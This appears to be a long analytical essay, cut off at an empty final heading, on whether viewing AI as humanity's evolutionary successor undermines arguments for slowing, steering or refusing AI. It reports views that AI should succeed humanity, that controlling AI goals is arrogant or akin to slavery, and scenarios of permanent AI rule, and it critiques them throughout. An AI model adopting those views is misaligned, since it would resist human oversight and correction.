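# Does treating AI as humanity's evolutionary successor weaken the case for governing it?

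## The claim that AI is humanity's successor, and what governing AI means

Most people talk about artificial intelligence (AI) as a tool or a product, but some AI researchers, technologists and investors describe it as the next stage of evolution. They say that life on Earth produced humans, humans are now producing machines that think, and those machines will take over humans' leading place. This successor narrative is older than the digital computer, but for most of its history it had little to do with law. It matters to law now because governments are deciding how far to control AI, and people who expect machines to take over may see little point in delaying them, or may think delay is wrong.

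Elon Musk, who heads the rocket company SpaceX and founded the AI company xAI, gave a very short version of the narrative on 5 October 2026. He wrote on X that spreading superintelligence (AI that outdoes people at every kind of mental work) to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", meaning humanity. A bootloader, as Arena's *The Silicon Man* explains, is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then has nothing more to do. The philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reprints the post, with a count of 5.6 million views, in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* Torres also includes a reply from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk's words allow a milder reading, since a computer does not necessarily delete its bootloader. Musk also still talks about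 the danger of AI. Garton Ash (2026) reports in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* that Musk sees a 10–20% chance of murderous robots.

*The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026), published two weeks before the post, counted Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI among those backing calls to slow AI down. Within a month, then, Musk had both supported slowing AI and described its spread beyond Earth as humanity's success. Whether those positions are consistent depends on what it means to call AI humanity's successor.

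### Three claims in one story

The narrative usually combines a description (AI continues evolution), a prediction (AI will replace humans whatever anyone does) and an evaluation (it should). Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, covers all three in one sentence of a talk abstract, *The future of AI*. He suggests that one may see AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step", and that anyone who sees it that way should embrace it.

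Musk's posts show that someone can keep making much the same prediction that AI will succeed humanity while changing his mind about whether that is good. In 2014, Arena recalls, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, and added that this was unfortunately looking more probable. In April 2025 he repeated the prediction without the regret. By October 2026 he counted the same outcome as success. The biologist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, concludes that Musk has made peace with the possibility.

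Other people accept one of these claims without the others. The writer David Shapiro (2026), for example, accepts the description in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*. He starts from a scheme in the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. Life 1.0, such as trees and insects, can do little beyond what its genes dictate. Life 2.0, mainly humans, can learn and pass knowledge on. Life 3.0 is a machine that can rewrite its own programs and upgrade its own hardware. Shapiro calls the scheme "entirely unassailable" as an account of the material facts, but disagrees with those who want humanity to step aside, a view he used to share. These positions are compatible because Tegmark's scheme ranks kinds of life by how far they can change themselves. It has no rule for which kinds survive, and trees and insects did not disappear when humans arrived.

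Some people who predict that AI will take over do not welcome it. An employee of a large AI laboratory, whom Teslo does not name, told her that superintelligence is something "we cannot stop at this point" and that permanent rule by AI would follow. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said. He made no appeal to evolution. His remark contains two separate predictions, that people will build superintelligence whatever anyone decides (the inevitability claim) and that humans must lose control once it exists. Someone could accept the inevitability claim and still think that laws made beforehand would affect what happens afterwards. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, sounds equally gloomy in Garton Ash's essay: "My intuition is, we're toast." But someone can expect a disaster without claiming that nobody can prevent it, and people who issue warnings generally hope that somebody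 will.

A June 2026 essay from the research group Forethought makes the evaluative claim without relying on evolution or inevitability. It presents a moral case for handover, meaning that humanity deliberately gives AI the direction of its future while humans survive. The essay argues that a future directed by humans will probably fall far short of what it could be, so handover only has to do better than that. It adds that human values will drift a long way over time in any event, and that a bargain is possible in which present-day values govern the nearby region of space while AI pursues the greatest value far away. If anything, this case depends on handover being avoidable, because there is little sense in arguing that humanity ought to choose something it cannot avoid. Sutton can consistently reply that he is recommending an attitude, courage in the face of what is coming anyway, but that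 is a weaker recommendation than it first appears.

In an interview that the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella titled *Martin Rees*, the astronomer Martin Rees treats humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. According to the interview's full title, humans should step aside if the machines are conscious. On those terms, humans would have no duty to step aside for machines that feel nothing, so the moral conclusion depends on a fact from outside evolutionary theory.

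"Replace" can also refer to different outcomes. Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be good, or at least acceptable. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes the news site Vox, which describes successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's "rightful heir" and would hand over the world even if humans went extinct. Torres objects that this leaves out a larger group, who want humans to turn themselves into digital beings and would hate to see an unrelated machine take their place. Torres also distinguishes people who expect ordinary humans to live alongside such beings from people who expect ordinary humans to vanish. Torres considers coexistence implausible because the new beings would have no use for the old ones, but that prediction is contestable.

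It is unclear how many people hold successionist views. Teslo, writing from San Francisco, thinks they are uncommon even there and finds handover far more widely accepted. Some of the evidence cited is weak. For example, Torres's *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) opens with the investor Peter Thiel hesitating at length when a *New York Times* columnist asked whether the human race should survive, though Thiel eventually said yes.

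### From Victorian machines to the Singularity

The evolutionary part of the story dates from the Victorian era. Within four years of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), the English writer Samuel Butler was treating machines as a new line of life that might come to rule its makers. The idea that machines could speed up their own development came a century later, in 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design machines better than itself, which would then do the same. Good wrote that it would be the last invention humans need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to its makers how to control it. Roberts (2026) quotes the full line in *AI*, but later retellings often drop the condition. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the evolutionary version its modern form in *Mind Children*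 (1988), which presents intelligent robots as humanity's offspring, who will inherit its culture but not its genes and will outgrow their parents. A passage in the same spirit, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, describes genes competing for four billion years until they "finally outsmarted themselves". The inventor Ray Kurzweil combined the evolutionary story with the idea of accelerating development in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which divides the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through biology and brains to technology, and argues that each arrives faster than the one before. Kurzweil expects humans to merge with their machines, which puts him nearer to Torres's larger group than to Moravec, who expects humans to give way to their robot offspring.

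The modern story combines two arguments that don't depend on each other. I. J. Good's argument requires only a machine that can improve machines, not a theory of evolution, and Samuel Butler's doesn't require a self-improving computer. Finding one half of the story convincing is therefore no reason to believe the other.

By Kurzweil's time, the predictions had also become more certain. In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev trace the idea that AI is "unavoidable" from the computer scientist John McCarthy through Good to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and then Kurzweil. McCarthy argued in 1961 that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems, and Kurzweil was certain that they would overtake human intelligence.

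Scholars call this way of thinking technological determinism, the view that technology follows a course that social choice hardly alters, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Technological autonomy is the stronger view that technology develops by its own logic, outside human control. A determinist might say that commercial pressure was always going to produce the smartphone, and that the smartphone then remade family life. Someone who believes in autonomy would add that the people who designed, financed and regulated the smartphone never really controlled it. Much of the criticism of both views comes from science and technology studies (STS), which examines how social forces shape science and technology.

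Oldenburg and Papyshev used that field's concepts to study one manifesto-like text from each of three camps, asking, among other things, how much room each text leaves for human choice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could wipe out humanity, represented one camp. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represented those who want faster development, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represented scholars concerned with present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps present the path of AI as largely fixed, and that this narrows the choices policymakers consider. Their own reading of the texts only partly fits that conclusion. MIRI wants an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI, so it presumably believes a halt is possible, and DAIR holds that communities can reshape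 or reject AI. The three texts also show only what their writers believe, not how they affect legislators who read them.

### Slow, steer or refuse

"Governing AI" covers several aims, and the successor narrative does not press on all of them equally.

Slowing AI means delaying its development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories did not ask anyone to give up the technology.

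Steering AI means changing its form or use while development continues. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, by requiring risk management and human oversight.

Refusing means deciding not to build a kind of system at all. The broadest refusal would be a permanent ban on AI more intelligent than humans. DAIR argues for a narrower kind, rejecting harmful systems even when engineers know how to build them. Refusing can be hard to distinguish from slowing. For example, in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, but only until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it.

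People who otherwise sound alike disagree about whether to slow AI or refuse it. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI risk, supports slowing because he wants scientists to have the time and resources to make superintelligence safe. He opposes refusing because, he writes in a passage that Torres quotes, a permanent ban would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Musk also rejects refusal, but for a different reason. In an October 2026 interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) renders in Chinese, Musk argues that no individual can stop the global race, so the choice is to watch or to take part, and taking part may give some power to correct the technology's course. This is an argument for steering AI, whether or not it justifies running an AI company.

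### A weaker argument, or a weaker will

The three claims in the successor narrative differ as arguments against governing AI. The description gives no reason by itself to leave AI ungoverned, since people manage many evolving things, from crops to viruses. The prediction, if true, would make refusing AI futile. It would count against slowing AI only if delay had no worthwhile benefit, and against steering it only if every approach led to the same outcome. The evaluation would make permanent refusal a moral mistake, but it could also be a reason to steer AI very carefully, because someone who wants a good heir has reason to care how it turns out.

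Only evidence about people can settle whether the successor narrative makes them less willing to govern AI. The answer may differ from whether the narrative weakens the argument for governing it, because voters and officials can be discouraged by a bad argument or ignore a good one. In a 2026 interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun worried that safety policy is hard to advance when prominent voices cannot agree that humans should stay in control, and that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their private beliefs carry unusual weight. James O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, suspects a subtler effect. O'Sullivan hears technology leaders pair the story of inevitable superintelligence with the message that only they can keep everyone safe from it. An audience that accepted this might still want AI governed, but leave the governing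 to the companies.

Both are plausible readings of a small, vocal circle, but neither measures a change in anyone's support for a law. Some evidence points the other way. A 2022 study by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, summarised by Oldenburg and Papyshev, examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments described AI as inevitable and disruptive and gave that as a reason for the state to lead and intervene, though intervention can mean subsidy as easily as restraint.

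People may also adopt successionism to justify work they have already chosen to do. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) begins with the discomfort of people who build AI while believing it is dangerous. Many tell themselves that the risk is small or that it is better for the good guys to get there first. A few, the essay suggests, decide that AI replacing humanity would be no tragedy. In such cases the decision to keep building came before the belief, so a survey that found successionists hostile to regulation would not show that successionism caused their hostility.

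## The case for welcoming AI as successor

Richard Sutton makes the fullest case for succession. He helped found reinforcement learning, in which AI programs learn by trial and error from rewards, and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Sutton argues first that succession will happen, then that people should be proud of it. Other successionists start from physics, moral philosophy or the meaning of life.

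### Sutton's four premises

Sutton set out the prediction in 2025 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*. It has four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

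Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to "augmented humans" is inevitable, though it could turn out well or badly.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sorts the premises of arguments about AI into present facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. Under that scheme, Sutton's first step states a present fact, the second and third are forecasts, and the fourth is a causal claim. None is an evaluation, so the four together cannot show that succession would be good.

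The argument's first step, that humanity has no common point of view, is a political claim, and it is true today. But the conclusion follows only if the disagreement lasts until superintelligence exists and nothing short of a common point of view could stop its development. Rival states have sometimes agreed on one narrow limit while agreeing on little else. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. Because the premise is political, governments can also make it false by coordinating, whereas they could not change a fact about the brain.

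The second step is mostly scientific. Brains are physical, and nobody has found a reason why researchers could not eventually explain them, though that could take twenty years or two hundred, depending partly on law and funding. The third step is partly technical, because it depends on whether machines can outdo humans, as programs did long ago at chess and Go. It also depends on whether companies and states choose to build machines that outdo humans at everything.

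The fourth step is the generalisation that greater intelligence brings power. Humans dominate other animals largely because they are cleverer, which supports it. The link is much weaker among humans, because armies, elections and property law also determine who has power. The cleverest people seldom run governments. A machine far more capable than humans might get round such institutions, but until it could, people would still write the rules on what it may own and control.

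### Why Sutton thinks people should be glad

Sutton defended his advice to Patel by saying that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a great success for science and the humanities. He also thinks it would be a turning point for the universe. Plants, animals and humans are replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child and know nothing about intelligence. The makers of a designed mind would understand it, could change it, and could build it to design other minds. Sutton sees this as the next step in a sequence from dust to stars, planets, life and now designed beings. He thinks people can choose whether to see those beings as offspring or as strangers.

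Patel replied that kinship gives people little reason to welcome a successor, since they would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even though Nazis are human. Sutton answered that most people have never had much say over who controls states or atom bombs, that the present world is "pretty bad", and that humans should not feel entitled to have the future go their way. But he accepted that change should be voluntary.

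Sutton is wary of attempts to control AI. In the abstract of his talk, he compares the politics of AI to the politics of people, and in both he advises against "centralized control based on fear/safety" and recommends decentralised cooperation. He gave a longer version at a Toronto conference in 2023, and Rifat summarises it in *What is the future of AI alignment?* Sutton asked who has the authority to set an AI's goals and called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best. He suggested treating some AI systems more like citizens than tools, and said that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be unethical. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars.

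Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who spoke alongside Sutton, said that history offers "virtually zero instances" of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Sutton agreed and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. The claim about history is wrong, at least for animals, since people hunted the moa and the great auk to extinction.

Sutton's advice is hard to reconcile with his prediction. If nobody can coordinate humanity, centralised control will not happen, and there is no need to argue against it. If people could achieve such control, his first premise is weaker than it looks, and anyone who follows his advice helps to keep it true. His wish for voluntary change raises the same difficulty, because finding out whether billions of people accept a successor, and acting on a refusal, would require the kind of common institution that he says humanity lacks.

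If Sutton's four steps are right, trying to prevent AI succession permanently would be futile. The steps include no date, so they give no reason against slowing AI development, though his distrust of fear-driven control counts against a legally enforced pause. He leaves room for some steering, such as safety rules for cars and a requirement of consent, but he would not have humans set the goals of every advanced AI system.

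### The charge of speciesism

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly went further and treated the preference for humans as a prejudice. In an argument with Elon Musk, he reportedly predicted that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk objected that humans would then be doomed, Page is said to have called him a "specieist". Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, place the argument at Musk's 44th birthday party in July 2015, while Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013.

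Musk repeated the story under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He told the court that OpenAI existed because of that insult (Roytburg 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived (Dawn, *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*). Musk had a stake in that account, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying the purpose he had helped found it for.

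Better evidence of Page's view comes from Max Tegmark, who had no stake in a lawsuit. *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, on Slashdot, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay that draws on Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In that account, Page argued passionately that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining digital minds would be wrong. On this view, slowing AI, refusing it, and most ways of steering it would all wrong the machines.

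The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970 in the debate about animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Singer argued that a being's interests deserve equal consideration whatever its species. Page's position leaves out two consequences of applying this principle to AI. First, a machine has interests to consider only if it can feel or want something. Second, even if it does have interests, human interests still count equally, and a person's interest in staying alive does not shrink because a more intelligent being exists. Singer insisted that intelligence does not determine how much a being's suffering matters. Letting "the best minds win" ranks beings by ability, which is close to what he was attacking.

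Musk has not clearly sided with those who welcome AI as humanity's successor, despite his post comparing humanity to a bootloader. In an interview released on 1 December 2026, which Huxiu published in Chinese, he repeated the comparison but said he remains on the human team. He hopes superintelligent AI will look after people.

### Human purpose and the laws of physics

In her Arena essay "The Silicon Man", Ginevra Lily Davis presents succession as a purpose for human life, writing that "Man evolved to mine the silicon." She argues that carbon compounds can organise themselves into living things without a designer, while silicon is a good material for digital minds but cannot assemble itself into a computer. Carbon-based life therefore had to come first and build silicon-based life.

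Davis knows that not every purpose is worth having. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined humans discovering that aliens had bred them for food, which would explain their existence without making it meaningful. Davis thinks that building superintelligence passes the tests that being bred for food fails. It matters on a cosmic scale, and it has a personal side, because developers train AI on the writing of nearly everyone who has ever posted on the internet. She calls the claim that the result would also be good the most tenuous part of the case. She describes building superintelligence as a bet that life has a point, which a greater mind might find.

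Her account of purpose does not support her conclusion. She defines it by comparison with a finch's curved beak, which exists because it cracks nuts. Finches with such beaks ate better and left more offspring. Human intelligence has no such link to computer chips, since no early human had more children because a distant descendant would one day purify silicon. Building superintelligence may be the most important thing humans ever do, but that would not make it the reason human intelligence exists.

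Teslo reads Davis's essay as welcoming human extinction. Davis does imagine a future in which only AI remains, but as a supposition rather than a prediction. Her view of control matters more for governance. She thinks humans can probably do nothing to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them. Even if she is right, trying to steer it could still be worthwhile, because people regularly reduce risks they cannot remove, as they do with seat belts. And if the goodness of the successor is the weakest part of her case, that is a reason to go slowly, which would defeat the purpose she describes only if it became permanent refusal.

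Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, calls for faster technological and economic growth and uses physics to justify it. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posted under the name Beff Jezos. The argument borrows from another physicist, Jeremy England, who proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends, under some conditions, to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of that energy. Living things do this well. E/acc's founders reasoned that an industrial civilisation does it better, that a more intelligent one would do it better still, and that people should go along with this tendency of the universe.

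The physics cannot choose between policies. The second law of thermodynamics says that the total entropy (roughly, disorder) of an isolated system never falls:

ΔS(system) + ΔS(surroundings) ≥ 0

A data centre can stay orderly only by heating its surroundings, and the same is true of a plant or a human institution. The second law of thermodynamics therefore doesn't favour AI succession, since a world that permanently banned superintelligence would obey it as strictly as a world covered in computers. England proposes that matter driven by an outside energy source tends to organise itself in ways that dissipate more energy. But the fact that a process dissipates energy quickly, as a forest fire does, is not a reason to start it.

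People who take the cosmic view disagree about where the universe is heading. A review of *Life 3.0* on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing contrasts Tegmark, who links the drive of life and technology to the spread of entropy, with the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who links technology to an opposing force that builds up order. Tegmark concludes that people should not want the universe's natural direction as a goal and that they have to steer. E/acc's supporters draw the opposite lesson. They oppose slowing or refusing AI and would leave steering mostly to markets and competition.

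### From "evolution leads here" to "we should help it"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume remarked that moral writers tend to begin with statements about what is and then move, without explanation, to what ought to be. A conclusion about what people should do needs at least one premise about what is good or right. Successionists leave that premise out, but so do others. Koçak and colleagues analysed interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that speakers left 42.5% of their evaluative premises unstated, a higher share than for any other kind of premise.

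T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, argued in his 1893 lecture "Evolution and Ethics" that people could not get their morals from the process that produced them, since the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. He thought people took "fittest" to mean "best", when it means only best suited to the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Huxley concluded that society makes ethical progress by "combating" the cosmic process, not by imitating it. Someone who shared that view could accept the whole successor narrative and treat it as a reason for stricter laws.

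In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer had confused the meanings of "more evolved" and "better". If the two meant the same, it would be silly to ask whether a more evolved thing is better, and it isn't silly. Later philosophers pointed out that two things can be identical even when it is reasonable to ask whether they are, as people once could about water and H₂O. So Moore did not prove that evolutionary success and goodness differ, but he did show that anyone who equates them has to argue for it. Huxley's lichen example suggests that this would be hard.

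Sutton can answer part of this criticism, because in the interview he does offer two values, self-understanding and dissatisfaction with the world as it is. But the inevitability of succession would justify only accepting it, not taking pride in it. People can accept that everyone dies, for example, without celebrating death or closing hospitals.

### The argument from better lives

A better reply does not use evolution as a guide. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that humans should arrange their own extinction if they can create artificial beings with much better lives. He blames evolution for making human lives go badly. Natural selection favoured traits that aided survival, whether or not they made people happy, and so left humans with ageing bodies, cruelty and desires they cannot satisfy.

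Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, and that designers will find it fairly easy to leave out humanity's vices. He adds the principle that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who will exist.

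Shiller defends the principle by starting from the widely accepted view that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain now. But a decision to keep burning coal, for example, changes who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who later suffer would not have existed without it. The wrong must therefore lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, rather than in making those particular people worse off. Shiller sees little difference between a duty to avoid the worse future and a reason to choose the better one. He argues that because land, energy and materials are limited, people should devote them to the beings who would benefit most from them.

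Shiller responds to several objections. One is that struggle and failure may give life some of its value, but he argues that designers could include them in better proportions than chance has given humans. Another is that medicine might improve people instead, but he expects creating new beings to be easier and the results to use fewer resources. Others value humanity for the diversity it adds, and he replies that artificial beings could vary more than people do and that a few small human communities could remain.

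He rules out force and suicide, and suggests that humanity could shrink over generations while its last members lived comfortably among their artificial descendants. He says only that replacement would be "good and decent", and accepts that people may have a right to have children anyway.

Shiller's argument is the best in the successionist literature because he states the value on which everything depends. It also supports far more governance than Sutton or Page would want. His conclusion holds only if the new beings are conscious and live well, so someone has to establish this before humans give way. Shiller himself calls it very reasonable to doubt that anyone could ever know. A mistake would be permanent, and if the machines felt nothing, everything he cares about would be lost. Waiting another century would sacrifice comparatively little if the good future then lasted for millions of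 years. The argument is therefore a reason to slow the transition, makes very careful steering necessary, and counts only against permanent refusal. It also depends on designers being able to choose what their creations are like. Davis doubts they have that power, and Sutton is reluctant to see them use it.

### Consent and attachment

Critics also object that successionists have not asked anyone whether they want AI to succeed humanity. Torres writes that approximately all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over. The figure is rhetorical, and Torres cites no poll for it, but no successionist has a public mandate. Torres also doubts that people would change their minds once they understood the promised paradise.

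Shiller's ban on force answers part of this objection, but it also makes human extinction very hard to bring about by permissible means. If people remain free to have children, some will, and their descendants will go on doing so. A policy that respected everyone's choice could still allow the creation of artificial minds, but humans would probably live alongside them. Replacing humanity entirely would require overriding the people who refused.

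Shiller regards attachment to humanity as a bias, like favouring one's own race or sex. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a racist wrongs people who exist, whereas someone who declines to create an artificial mind leaves no one worse off. The charge of bias would apply to mistreating digital minds that already existed and could suffer. Bernard Williams, in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006), also denied that loyalty to humanity resembles racism. He thought people had to judge from a human point of view because the universe has no point of view of its own. He imagined wise, benevolent aliens who decide that the world would be better without humans, and suggested that a person who sided with them would have misunderstood what ethics is for.

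The political philosopher G. A. Cohen gave another reason for attachment in "Rescuing Conservatism" (2011). He argued that people rightly want to keep valuable things that exist, even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. Parents, for example, do not want to exchange their child for a happier one. Shiller could answer that his proposal exchanges nobody, because it concerns people not yet born. But people also care about languages, families and projects that exist now and that only later generations can carry on. Still, Cohen did not think existing value outweighed every possible improvement, and Shiller promises a very large one.

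Artificial descendants might carry on some of what people care about. John Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that creating them could make human lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would then continue after present people die. His argument does not require humans to give way to them, so a person could accept it and still want laws that keep humans in charge.

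Many technologists try to avoid the conflict between attachment and succession by expecting to become the successors themselves. Torres complains that the term "successionism" obscures this group, and cites Sam Altman's view that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence and Dario Amodei's suggestion that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. Sutton's conclusion includes augmented humans as well as AI among the possible successors.

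The quotations show that such people take posthumans seriously, but not that they want ordinary humans to disappear, and Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say he wants this. Still, the distinction between the two kinds of successor affects what each group has reason to ask of governments. A person content for any sufficiently capable machine to inherit the world can be careless about its goals. Someone who hopes to live on inside a machine needs it to preserve human memories and wishes, and so has a strong personal interest in influencing how others build it.

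## The case that competition fixes the course of AI

Competition alone might be enough to make AI take over. If the companies and countries that use AI outcompete the rest, everyone ends up using it, including people who wish nobody had built it. Someone can therefore expect this without believing that the universe has a direction or that machine minds would be worth more than human ones.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) is the boldest recent version of this argument. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil have a commercial interest in this conclusion because they founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy. The company's website, as quoted in Fortune, puts the world's wages at around $60 trillion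 a year, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

Their prediction is narrower than the successor narrative, because machines could do every job and still belong to people who decide what the machines are for.

### A tech tree that nobody designed

Barnett and colleagues begin with the order in which inventions appear. Most technologies depend on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on lens grinding. Together, these technologies form a "tech tree", which Barnett and colleagues think people discover rather than design.

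Their main evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium using electricity. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were normal and that only discoveries made once needed explaining. Barnett and colleagues see the pattern in AI too. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

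These cases show that few inventors are indispensable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would still have got cheap aluminium from Héroult, so one engineer who refuses to work on AI probably delays it very little. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry and lived in countries where patents and markets rewarded a cheaper metal. We can't infer from their simultaneous discovery what would have happened if both governments had banned the process.

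Societies that developed apart are a better test, because they shared neither science nor laws. Barnett and colleagues point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies.

The founders argue that competition keeps people from refusing the technologies they discover. They accept that governments have held back nuclear power, but say this was easy because coal and gas also make electricity. They think nuclear weapons are a better guide, since nothing else does the same job and many countries built them. They accept human cloning as a real exception, but say it would take decades to give any country an advantage. They therefore limit their final claim to technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".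 They think AI is one of these because a machine could in principle do any task, so a country that went without it would soon fall far behind.

They also reject the hope that companies will build AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They argue that full automation will therefore win in the long run.

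The argument from competition holds only if competitors are free to automate fully. Computers fly airliners for most of a journey, but regulators require every airline to use two pilots, so no airline loses customers to a rival that has dispensed with them. A government can impose such a rule on every company in its territory but not on companies abroad, so the argument is much stronger for competition between countries than within one.

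Barnett and colleagues concede that delaying or regulating a technology may be possible, and claim only that people cannot give it up altogether. Their inevitability claim therefore counts against refusing AI, and against steering it towards tools that leave people in work, but not against slowing it. They oppose delay because automation would bring medical cures and great wealth, which they want as soon as possible. Barnett had earlier estimated the chance of wages falling below what people need to live on at roughly one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He and his colleagues answer that governments already redistribute income on a huge scale and would share the new wealth too. If so, a good outcome depends on tax and welfare laws, which people would have to pass and defend once their labour no longer gave them bargaining power.

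### Heilbroner's soft determinism

The economist Heilbroner (1967) made a more careful version of the argument nearly sixty years earlier in *Do Machines Make History?*. He started from Karl Marx's remark that hand-mills produced feudal lords and steam-mills industrial capitalists. He asked whether technology develops in a fixed order, and whether it then determines what kind of society people live in.

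Heilbroner thought technologies develop in a broadly fixed order. He cited simultaneous invention, the rarity of sudden leaps (nobody in 1700 was trying to extract power from the atom) and scientists' readiness to predict what technology would do decades ahead. He attributed this order to limits in knowledge and workmanship. Hero of Alexandria described a steam device in antiquity, but a steam industry needed large, accurate iron cylinders and other trades able to supply them. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton struggled to make a piston fit. Heilbroner said these arguments made a fixed order plausible but did not prove it.

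Heilbroner was more cautious about society, and recommended what the philosopher William James called "soft determinism". A steam-powered factory needs workers who arrive on time and managers who supervise them, but the United States and the Soviet Union ran similar factories under opposite political systems. He expected computers to bring more technicians and bureaucrats, and said nobody could tell whether capitalists or commissars would be in charge.

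Heilbroner also noted that governments influence which inventions take hold. Manufacturers in France and England had tried making machines from interchangeable parts, but the method failed to spread there for lack of state interest or market demand. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. He concluded that technology feels like an outside force mainly when it changes fast and the institutions for directing it are still rudimentary. He expected the problem to last until the public had far more control over technology. Because he saw determinism largely as a description of weak governance, his account gives little reason to avoid strengthening it.

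The word "determinism" also has several meanings, as the political scientist Bruce Bimber showed in an essay that appears with Heilbroner's in Smith's collection *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994). In the normative sense, technology rules a society because people have let efficiency and productivity replace moral and political judgement. In the nomological sense, the laws of nature and the present state of technology allow only one future, whatever anyone wants. In the third sense, unintended consequences, technology escapes control because inventions have effects that nobody foresaw. Bimber thought that only the nomological sense deserved the name. People can change their norms, and unforeseen effects are not necessarily inevitable.

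Barnett and colleagues write as if they held the nomological view, but they derive the future from "hard physical constraints combined with unavoidable economic incentives". Only the physical constraints are laws of nature. The incentives depend on what governments tax, subsidise, buy and forbid, and calling them unavoidable assumes governments cannot change them. The best reason to think they cannot is that when one country changes its own incentives, its rivals' incentives stay the same.

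### How rivalry can select technologies

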